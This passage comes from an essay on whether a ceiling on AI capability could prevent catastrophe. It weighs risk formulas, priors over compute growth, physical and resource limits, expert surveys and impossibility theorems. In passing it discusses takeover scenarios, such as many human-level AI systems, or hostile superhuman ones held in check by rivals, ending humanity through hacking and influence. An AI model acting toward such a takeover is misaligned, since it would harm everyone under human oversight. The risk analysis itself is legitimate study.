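For the moderate optimist, Grossi's first correction raises d from 12.5 to 18.75 per cent and the confidence needed from 60 to 73 per cent. The second raises the confidence needed to 76 per cent. The exact size of the correction is debatable because it rests on the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no evidence should treat all possibilities as equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial. Cappelen and colleagues also defined their 50 per cent as the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, so a careful forecaster could have allowed for the dependence already. Still, a forecaster who chooses the numbers one at a time can easily forget it.

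Grossi also describes a dependence that matters more for ceilings. If an accident led governments to cut off money for AI research and someone built powerful AI anyway, people would be worse at controlling it because they had stopped studying it. Mistaken faith in a ceiling could also raise d, if companies and governments neglected safety work because they expected progress to stop. Doubling the moderate optimist's d from 12.5 to 25 per cent raises the confidence needed from 60 to 80 per cent.

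Dung makes the opposite criticism in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025). Any list of survival stories may be incomplete, and each missing story makes the estimate of d too high. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He therefore argues that the method of Cappelen and colleagues gives an upper bound on the risk. The traditional method adds up the ways AI could destroy humanity and gives a lower bound, because it leaves out any ways nobody has thought of.

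In reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of the reasons for staying away, so any other reason would be surprising. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because nobody has the experience of superhuman AI that people have of friends and parties. Grossi thinks no one can put a sensible number on the missing stories. If together they have a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity, his 6.25 per cent estimate of the risk falls to 3.125. If they are four separate stories with a 50 per cent chance each, it falls to 0.39.

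Someone who believes in some unlisted protection therefore needs much less confidence in a ceiling. If d is 6.25 per cent, 20 per cent confidence is enough to keep the risk to 5 per cent. But they are relying mainly on the unlisted protection.

The formula can also understate the confidence needed, because it assumes that a ceiling removes the risk completely. If a ceiling leaves a risk s, for example from large numbers of human-level systems, the confidence needed rises to (d − r)/(d − s). With the cultural plateau fan's d, a residual risk of 2 per cent raises the confidence needed from 90 to 94 per cent. If s is larger than r, no amount of confidence in the ceiling is enough.

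### Guessing where a ceiling might lie

There is little direct evidence about where a capability ceiling lies, so a natural starting point is a prior, the probability someone assigns before looking at the details of the case. Two simple priors illustrate the uses and limits of this approach.

The first spreads the probability evenly over all the places where the ceiling might be. The inputs to AI could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude, according to an estimate from physical limits that the next section explains. If the ceiling is equally likely to fall in each of them, the chance that it falls in the next two is 2/23, or 9 per cent, and the chance for the next five is 5/23, or 22 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of protection on this basis, a person would have to believe that the inputs could grow by almost 21 orders of magnitude without AI becoming dangerous.

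The second prior uses the length of the trend so far. Suppose that growth has already run for n orders of magnitude and that we are at a random point in its whole course, no more likely to be near the beginning than near the end. The probability that the trend ends within the next k orders of magnitude is then

k/(n + k)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this kind of reasoning famous in 1993. The trend ends within the next k only if the part already completed, n, is at least n/(n + k) of the whole. Since every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that it does is 1 − n/(n + k) = k/(n + k). With n = 10 and k = 2, the chance is 2/12, or about 17 per cent.

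Both results depend heavily on choices that the evidence doesn't settle.

| Prior | Ends in the next 2 orders of magnitude | Ends in the next 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 10 orders of magnitude | 20% | 50% |
| Even spread over 23 | 9% | 22% |
| Even spread over 40 | 5% | 13% |
| Trend has run for 2 orders of magnitude | 50% | 71% |
| Trend has run for 10 | 17% | 33% |
| Trend has run for 20 | 9% | 20% |

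The starting point of a trend is partly a matter of taste. The compute used to train the largest models has grown by roughly nine or ten orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet set off the deep learning boom. Counting from the simple neural networks of the late 1950s gives about 20 orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks current progress depends on a newer technique, such as training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, might count only two or three. All three starting points are reasonable, and the chance that the trend ends soon ranges from 9 to 50 per cent depending on the choice.

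The choice of scale matters even more. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude makes a ceiling as likely to fall between 10 and 100 units of compute as between 100 and 1,000. Spreading it evenly over the amount of compute would put nearly all the probability in the last few orders of magnitude, and the chance of a ceiling in the next two orders of magnitude would be about one in 10²¹. Ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer either spread. Orders of magnitude seem the better choice because equal multiples of compute have tended to bring comparable improvements in AI, but choosing them for that reason relies on evidence about AI.

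Continued progress also changes the forecast differently under the two priors. Under the even spread, each order of magnitude that passes without a ceiling makes a ceiling in the next one more likely, because fewer places remain for it. On Gott's reasoning, the longer a trend has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The two can be partly combined. If physics ends the trend within 23 orders of magnitude, the 17 per cent chance of an end in the next two rises to 24 per cent.

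These numbers are less favourable to the hope of a low enough ceiling than they appear, for two further reasons. First, Gott's rule is about the end of a trend, and a trend can end because investors lose patience. That would be a plateau, perhaps a short one, rather than a ceiling. Second, both priors are about inputs, whereas the danger threshold is a level of capability. Even if inputs have room to grow by 23 more orders of magnitude, capability could level off after three because extra compute no longer helped, or it could pass the danger threshold within one. To use either prior, one has to estimate how many orders of magnitude of inputs separate today's AI from the threshold. For large cyberattacks the answer may be close to zero, in which case the prior chance of a low enough ceiling is also close to zero, whichever row of the table one uses.

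### Whether human level is a natural stopping point

An even spread treats every level as equally likely, but some people think a ceiling at human level is especially likely. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next words of text written by people, and there is no text by anyone much cleverer than people. Learning by imitation might therefore bring AI quickly to human level and then stall for lack of better examples.

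This is a serious reason to expect a slowdown somewhere near human ability, but a weaker reason to expect a ceiling there, partly because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. If a page gives a very large number followed by its prime factors, the author could have chosen the factors first and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right has to find the factors from the number, which is much harder. A model also learns from the combined work of doctors, programmers, lawyers and chemists, so it could be more capable overall than any single human without being better than the best human in any one field.

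AI can also learn from results instead of examples. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves became better than the best human players. Similar training is possible in programming and mathematics, because software tests and proof checkers can show whether an answer is right without asking a human. The likelihood of a low enough ceiling depends largely on whether the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe can be trained this way. A program can play millions of games of Go in a few days, but no one can run a million elections or wars to find out which strategy works. Slow and expensive feedback might keep AI near human level in long-term strategy for a long time, while it far surpasses people at writing software.

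There is no biological reason to expect machines to stop at human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to be small enough for a baby to be born, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. In the tests mentioned above, AI did better than champion debaters at persuasion and better than most experts at laboratory troubleshooting. This suggests that human level is not a barrier in those tasks at least, though both tests were narrow.

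Suppose someone nevertheless gives a 30 per cent chance to a ceiling around human level and spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over the 23 orders of magnitude. If the danger threshold is above human level and five orders of magnitude away, the chance of a low enough ceiling is 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/23, or 45 per cent. That is about twice the earlier figure but half the 90 per cent that a supporter of the cultural plateau argument needs. To reach 90 per cent, they would have to give a ceiling at human level a probability of about 87 per cent.

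### Technologies that ran into limits

Many technologies have stopped improving on some measure after decades of rapid growth, and their histories are a rough guide to what a limit on AI might look like.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that no heat engine can convert more than a fraction 1 − Tc/Th of its heat into work, where Th is the temperature of the heat source and Tc that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. The best steam engines of the time converted only a few per cent of their fuel's energy into work. The best gas power stations now convert more than 60 per cent, against a Carnot limit of roughly 85 per cent at the temperatures they use. No engineer has found a way round the limit, but it was so far above the engines of 1824 that railways, steamships and factories all developed using engines well below it. The limit also applies only to efficiency,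 so anyone who wanted more power could build a larger engine or more of them.

Aircraft speed has plateaued for reasons that have little to do with fundamental physics. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane reached an airspeed of about 50 kilometres an hour in 1903. In 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance jet reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, which is still the record for a jet with a crew. Airliners have been slower since Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003. Flying faster uses more fuel, heats the aircraft and produces a sonic boom, and few passengers will pay for it. Rockets, a different method, went much faster, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 kilometres an hour in 1969. Aircraft had passed the danger threshold decades before their speed levelled off, since the bomber that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had a top speed below 600 kilometres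 an hour.

The third case is the clock rate of computer chips, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. It rose about five-thousandfold between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and its fastest chips of 2004, which ran at 3.8 billion steps a second. It has risen little since, to about 6 billion in the fastest desktop processors, because faster chips became too hot. Computing kept improving because manufacturers used their transistors to put many processors on one chip. Graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once at modest clock rates, turned out to suit neural networks very well. The recent growth of AI happened almost entirely after clock rates had levelled off.

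All three histories support the idea that growth on a particular measure eventually ends, but they offer little support for the other things the hope requires. Heat engines changed the world far below their limit, aircraft became dangerous before they stopped getting faster, and a new approach got round the limit on clock rates. I can't turn this small sample into a probability, partly because these cases are famous for having met limits. A fair count would need technologies chosen without knowing how each one ended. The three cases also differ from AI in that a jet engine can't help design its successor.

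### Who has to prove what

Philosophers disagree about which side bears the burden of proof. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts it on people who expect AI to improve itself so fast that it soon becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, and argues that it needs correspondingly strong evidence.

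If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, so most defenders of an intelligence explosion assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares this model with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the growth of the time and predicted an infinite population in 2026. United Nations projections now show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

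He adds four more reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be made instantaneous and the rest can't be improved, it will run only ten times faster.
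- Resources and physical laws get in the way. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance grows more slowly than inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential increases in compute have brought at best linear improvements.

The history of computer chips is central to Thorstad's case. Bostrom calculates the speed of AI progress by dividing the effort that goes into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. He takes Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, as a sign that roughly constant effort can produce exponential improvement, so that recalcitrance falls as systems get better. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and the doubling continued only because companies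 spent vastly more on it. Intelligence also did not keep pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on people who reject the case for danger. These critics usually attack steps in the argument without saying how humanity will survive, and the four survival stories are meant to make them explain how. Vredenburgh says this reverses the usual order by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asking what could save it, rather than assuming that humanity will carry on and asking what could go wrong. The technical plateau story faces three difficulties: AI may help to improve AI, human-level systems may be dangerous in large numbers, and money and talent are pouring into a field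 where more compute has reliably brought better results.

One good reply to Thorstad is that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, over which even slow progress could add up to a lot, and Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. Progress can also speed up despite diminishing returns if AI systems do most of the research and the income from them pays for more AI researchers, because the effort can then grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad notes that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. He also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published after his paper appeared, is now the obvious candidate, though it doesn't measure intelligence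 as such.

One objection to Cappelen and colleagues is that people don't normally have to describe how humanity will survive a new technology before they may believe that it will. Humanity has survived every technology so far, and for most of them nobody listed survival stories in advance. Dung takes the fairest position. He reads the survival stories as evidence that neither side may treat its view as the default, and he thinks both should be confident only when they have strong arguments.

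The burden of proof matters less to the case for a ceiling than it seems, because Thorstad's arguments are about the speed of progress. He says explicitly that they don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, and a person could accept all five and still expect AI to pass the danger threshold in 2060. His arguments do affect d. If AI improves slowly, rival projects and governments have more time to react, and one system is less likely to end up dominating the world. If AI never gains godlike powers, someone has to show in detail how it could end humanity through hacking, money and influence. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. If the danger is far off, today's safety research may be irrelevant to the systems that eventually cause it. His arguments therefore support a lower estimate of the risk, which, through the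 formula, reduces the need for a ceiling, but they do little to show that a ceiling exists.

Thorstad's standard also applies to the hope for a ceiling. The claim that no method will pass a particular level of ability for thousands of years is a strong one about the future of science. Showing that nobody has proved the danger may justify doubting it, but that is far from justifying 90 per cent confidence in a limit.

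### What experts expect

People often quote expert surveys in support of a ceiling, but whether the surveys support one depends on how the questions are worded. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a panel report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

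That is a large majority, but the question was about current approaches. A researcher who expected a new kind of AI to reach AGI within ten years would have answered the same way as one who thought AGI was impossible. The result is evidence that many specialists believe in a method-bound ceiling, but it doesn't show whether another method would pass it. The respondents were self-selected and answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. "Current approaches" has also become harder to interpret, as companies have combined larger models with new training methods and with tools that the models use.

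In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question more useful for this purpose. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

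Older surveys gave broadly similar results. Thorstad cites one from 2016 in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 40 years and a 90 per cent chance within 100. He notes that the answers depended somewhat on how the question was asked, so small differences between surveys mean little.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped to write, gives no such probabilities, but it treats three outcomes as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, for instance because data or energy ran short, continue at about its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. The first outcome is closest to the hope of a low enough ceiling, but shortages of data and energy are resource ceilings, and a plateau that begins before 2030 could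 be over by 2040.

The other 20 per cent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the forecast chance that a panel won't agree that AGI exists before 2100, and a ceiling is only one possible reason for that. AGI might arrive in 2120, governments might ban it, or a war or an economic collapse might stop the research. AI might exceed the best professionals in nearly every occupation but fail the definition because of two or three exceptions, or the panel might disagree about whether the definition had been met. The figure is also a median of individual forecasts, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the experts think AGI is impossible. And a ceiling just below this definition of AGI would be very high, probably above the danger threshold for cyberattacks and perhaps above the threshold for biological weapons.

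Even if the whole 20 per cent were the probability of a ceiling low enough to prevent a catastrophe, it would not justify relying much on one. A person who accepted a 5 per cent risk would still have to believe that the danger without a ceiling was at most 6.25 per cent, since 0.8 × 6.25 is 5. That is half the moderate optimist's figure and about an eighth of the cultural plateau fan's.

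## What physics and resources allow

Some limits on AI are beyond dispute. Ordinary computers need a minimum amount of energy for each calculation, and supplies of chips, electricity, money and data are finite. Whether any of these limits protects people depends on how far it is above current systems.

### The minimum energy of a calculation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a certain amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. The usual illustration is a box that contains a single gas molecule. If the molecule is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. To do this, remove the partition between the halves and push a piston in from the right until the molecule can only be on the left. One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where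 T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Halving the volume therefore takes at least this much work:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter afterwards, so all this energy goes into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which gives the earlier figure of about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. A colder computer could erase more bits per joule, but on Earth refrigeration would use up the energy saved.

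Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which. Similarly, a chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8. Those 8 erased bits account for most of the ten per operation that Forethought assumed when it put the limit about six and a half orders of magnitude above current chips.

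Conventional chips will probably stop far short of that limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the highest efficiency that CMOS, the technology used in almost all current processors, could reach. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold its state reliably, and a single 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The chip also has to charge the wires between them. Ho and colleagues drew random values for each of these quantities many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Allowing for the difference in precision, this is about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

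Even 200-fold is a lot of room for improvement. The efficiency of AI chips improved by about 28 per cent a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 22 years.

Reversible computing could use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit by computing without erasing information. A reversible AND gate, for example, outputs its two inputs along with the answer. To clear these extra outputs without erasing them, the computer copies the final answer and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns its memory to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and needs extra memory. The circuits also have to switch slowly, because charging a wire quickly wastes energy. A company that used such chips would save electricity but need many more of them to do the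 same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign of the chip. If engineers managed it, energy per operation would no longer have a fixed minimum.

### Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude

Forethought's estimate of how far effective compute could grow combines three factors: chip efficiency, the energy that AI chips receive, and the ability that software gets out of each operation. Since the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add.

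The chip factor is six orders of magnitude, the gap between current chips and Landauer's limit. The production factor is about five orders of magnitude, the product of the two increases described earlier, a hundredfold in AI's share of electricity and 3,000-fold in the energy the economy captures. Collecting all the Sun's energy with panels in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

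The software factor is the largest, at 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates that a human brain does 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, and assumes that a future model, which the note calls GPT-6, will need 10²⁹ operations of training to become about as useful as a person. That model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a human, so software has at least five orders of magnitude of room to improve. Software could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, could learn from much better material and have brains that evolved by blind search. Forethought takes its estimate of this extra room, 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, from another 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

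More than half of the 23 orders of magnitude therefore comes from a factor that no physical law determines. The range for that factor is a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, so its midpoint is only as reliable as the estimates at either end.

The 10²⁹-operation training run is a second weak point, because nobody is known to have carried out a run of that size. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ operations, and the largest run in a list by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Oddly, the method also finds more room for better software the more training AI needs to match a person. If a run the size of Grok 4's were enough to match a person, the gap to the brain would be 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of five. Estimates of how much calculation the brain does also differ by several orders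 of magnitude, and any error in the estimate used changes the result by the same factor.

The production factor also has problems. Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, but Ostrovsky reports that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026. Thirty gigawatts would be nearly 1 per cent, so AI may already have used up part of the hundredfold increase. The 3,000-fold increase in energy is physically possible but hard to imagine in practice. Increasing today's electricity supply that much would mean covering roughly half of the Earth's surface, including the oceans, with solar panels.

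The table shows what happens if each factor is cut to a cautious value.

| Factor | Forethought | Cautious value | Basis of the cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 7 | Starts from a run the size of Grok 4 and takes the low end for gains beyond the brain |
| Chip technology | 6 | 2 | CMOS chips only |
| Chip production | 5 | 3 | AI's share of electricity grows tenfold and the supply a hundredfold |
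| Total | 23 | 12 | |

The cautious total of twelve orders of magnitude halves the estimate. If the ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere in the remaining range, the chance that it lies within the next five orders of magnitude rises from 22 to 42 per cent. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training compute grew about 10,000-fold. If software also halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, in line with one widely used estimate, effective compute grew by almost six orders of magnitude. Over those four years, OpenAI's models went from rudimentary text generation to solving difficult problems. Twelve orders of magnitude would still allow two more increases of that size. Without further progress in software, five orders of magnitude would remain, nearly enough for one.

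This does not show how much ability the extra compute would add, which depends on whether returns diminish. Forethought is also less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The note is good evidence that physics does not place a ceiling close to current AI, but it gives little support for any particular number.

### The brain as an existence proof

If Anyone Builds It's *won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, argues that limits on electricity and data need not stop AI from becoming as capable as a person, because humans need very little of either. A human body runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. In 30 years a brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours, half the electricity that an average American household uses in one year. According to Ostrovsky, training the final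 version of Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20, while Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion.

The human brain is a general intelligence that runs on about 20 watts and learns from a few hundred million words and a childhood's worth of experience, so no law of nature can require gigawatts or trillions of words to build one. Any fundamental ceiling set by energy or data must therefore be at or above human level.

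The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the lifetime figures leave out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a baby's brain. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, but finding that information took an enormous search. Children also learn by handling objects and talking to people who correct them, which a model trained on text can't do.

The brain also doesn't show that engineers will find a way to match it, or when. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The brain is not made of transistors, and transistors may not be able to reach its efficiency. Nor does the brain show that abilities above human level are possible. The existence proof is not evidence against Byrnes's view that language models will never acquire certain abilities, because that view is about one method of building AI.

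### Electricity, chips, money and data

Resource ceilings are much closer than physical ones. In 2024, before the recent boom, Epoch AI examined whether the compute used to train the largest models, then growing about fourfold a year, could keep growing at that rate until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint would permit.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
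|---|---|---|
| Electricity, spread over several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would be the first constraint to limit the size of runs, followed by chips. Latency, the delay as signals pass through a model step by step, also limits how much training fits into a few months.

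The electricity estimate began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100 chips and needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need 5,000 times the power if nothing else changed. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, roughly 200 times that of Llama 3.1.

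By 2026 electricity had become an obstacle. The International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks for data centres, with waits measured in years. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of global demand, up from 485 in 2025. Ostrovsky, extending the recent trend, says that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. Running constantly, they would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, almost the IEA's figure for all data centres worldwide. Unless American data centres sit idle much of the time, either the trend will slow or the IEA's projection is too low.

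Ostrovsky thinks electricity supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with hardware and operators who can pay for chips can usually pay for power. Companies that can't get a grid connection burn natural gas on site. xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days this way. Frontier training might need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than any American power station generates, but companies could split the training among several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable.

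Chip production is still growing very fast, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Memory is also a bottleneck, because a chip running a model spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand for their output roughly tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain, but if the trends continue, access to the best models will become more expensive and ordinary users will move to smaller ones.

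Such a shortage wouldn't make AI scarce enough to matter for safety. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. The earlier example of a takeover by many human-level systems assumed one million of them.

The leading companies can also increase their compute faster than chip production grows for a while, by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they held a quarter and their compute grew three- to fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would hold all of it after about three to eight years. They could then grow only as fast as the total, so growth in their compute is likely to slow at that point if nothing else slows it sooner.

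Of the possible limits, analysts disagree most about money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the plan. Much of the lending depends on suppliers. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. But investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 per cent interest instead of 5.75, and would be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

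The Information takes the opposite view and calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and says that meeting demand by 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion in investment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate. Both views may be right, since lenders can lend freely for several years and then stop. The Anthropic loans rest on the expectation that revenue will keep growing, and if it didn't, lending could stop quickly.

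The estimate for data spans more than three orders of magnitude, the widest range of the four constraints in the 2024 table. The supply of human-written text grows slowly. Training on problems with checkable answers produces new data as the model works, but *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that this method's potential is bounded, and slow feedback limits its use for skills such as long-term strategy.

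### Why a shortage usually means a delay

Shortages raise prices, and high prices pay for new supply. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If the price of electricity tripled, the total cost would rise by less than a fifth. A buyer who would still find the chip worthwhile can outbid almost any other user of electricity or pay for a new power station. New construction raises the ceiling, but it takes time. Epoch AI estimates one to three years for a very large data centre and four or five for Meta's Hyperion project.

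Researchers also learn to do more with the same resources. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A compute shortage makes efficiency research more valuable, but a long one would slow it, because researchers need compute for experiments.

Even under a pessimistic forecast of funding, growth in training compute slows but doesn't stop. *Slowdown After 2028* supposes that companies build training systems worth $140 billion in 2028 and can't raise more after that. The compute of these systems would have grown about 2,000-fold since 2022. From then on it would grow only as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050. A 100,000-fold increase takes a little over eight years at fourfold growth a year and 34 years at 1.4-fold growth. The slower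 rate would give safety researchers about 26 more years to work, which could matter enormously, but the delay would end within the lifetime of today's children.

A shortage could become a lasting ceiling in unusual cases, for example if governments or investors gave up on AI for good, or if a war destroyed the chip industry and nobody rebuilt it. If the stock of chips then stayed fixed forever, software would eventually reach a limit too, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. Nobody knows how good the best of those programs would be. Any such ceiling would last only as long as people's decisions or misfortunes kept it in place.

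## What mathematical proofs of AI's limits show

A valid mathematical proof would establish a fundamental ceiling, because no new method or larger budget can get round it. Researchers have proved a good deal about what computers, learning algorithms and language models cannot do, and some writers conclude that powerful AI is impossible. Whether a theorem supports that conclusion depends on four questions:

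1. Does the limit apply to humans too? If it does, it can't keep AI below human level.
2. Does it concern the worst case or typical cases? A task can be impossible to get right every time and still be easy nearly every time.
3. Does it still hold for a system with tools, memory and extra steps?
4. Would a catastrophe require the impossible task?

### Undecidability and Gödel's theorem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would run forever if H's answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D would be wrong, so H can't exist.

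The proof rules out a method that can correctly tell whether any given program will stop, but programmers routinely show that particular programs stop. People have no general method either. For example, a short program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it found one. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have failed to settle that conjecture since 1742.

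No known route to catastrophe requires an AI to solve this problem. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, gives the example of a program that changes its own behaviour as it runs. Nobody can model such programs mathematically in general, yet a computer can run them. Undecidability limits what anyone can predict about programs, which is different from limiting how capable they are. It may be a bigger problem for safety researchers than for AI. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, so a universal test for dangerous AI is impossible. Engineers can still verify particular programs, especially ones they have designed to be easy to check.

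The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem by Kurt Gödel shows that human minds differ from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems that include basic arithmetic and derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules. If such a system is consistent, there is a true sentence, G, that it cannot prove. Lucas reasoned that a human can see that G is true. He concluded that, since this works for any machine that follows fixed rules, no such machine can equal the human mind.

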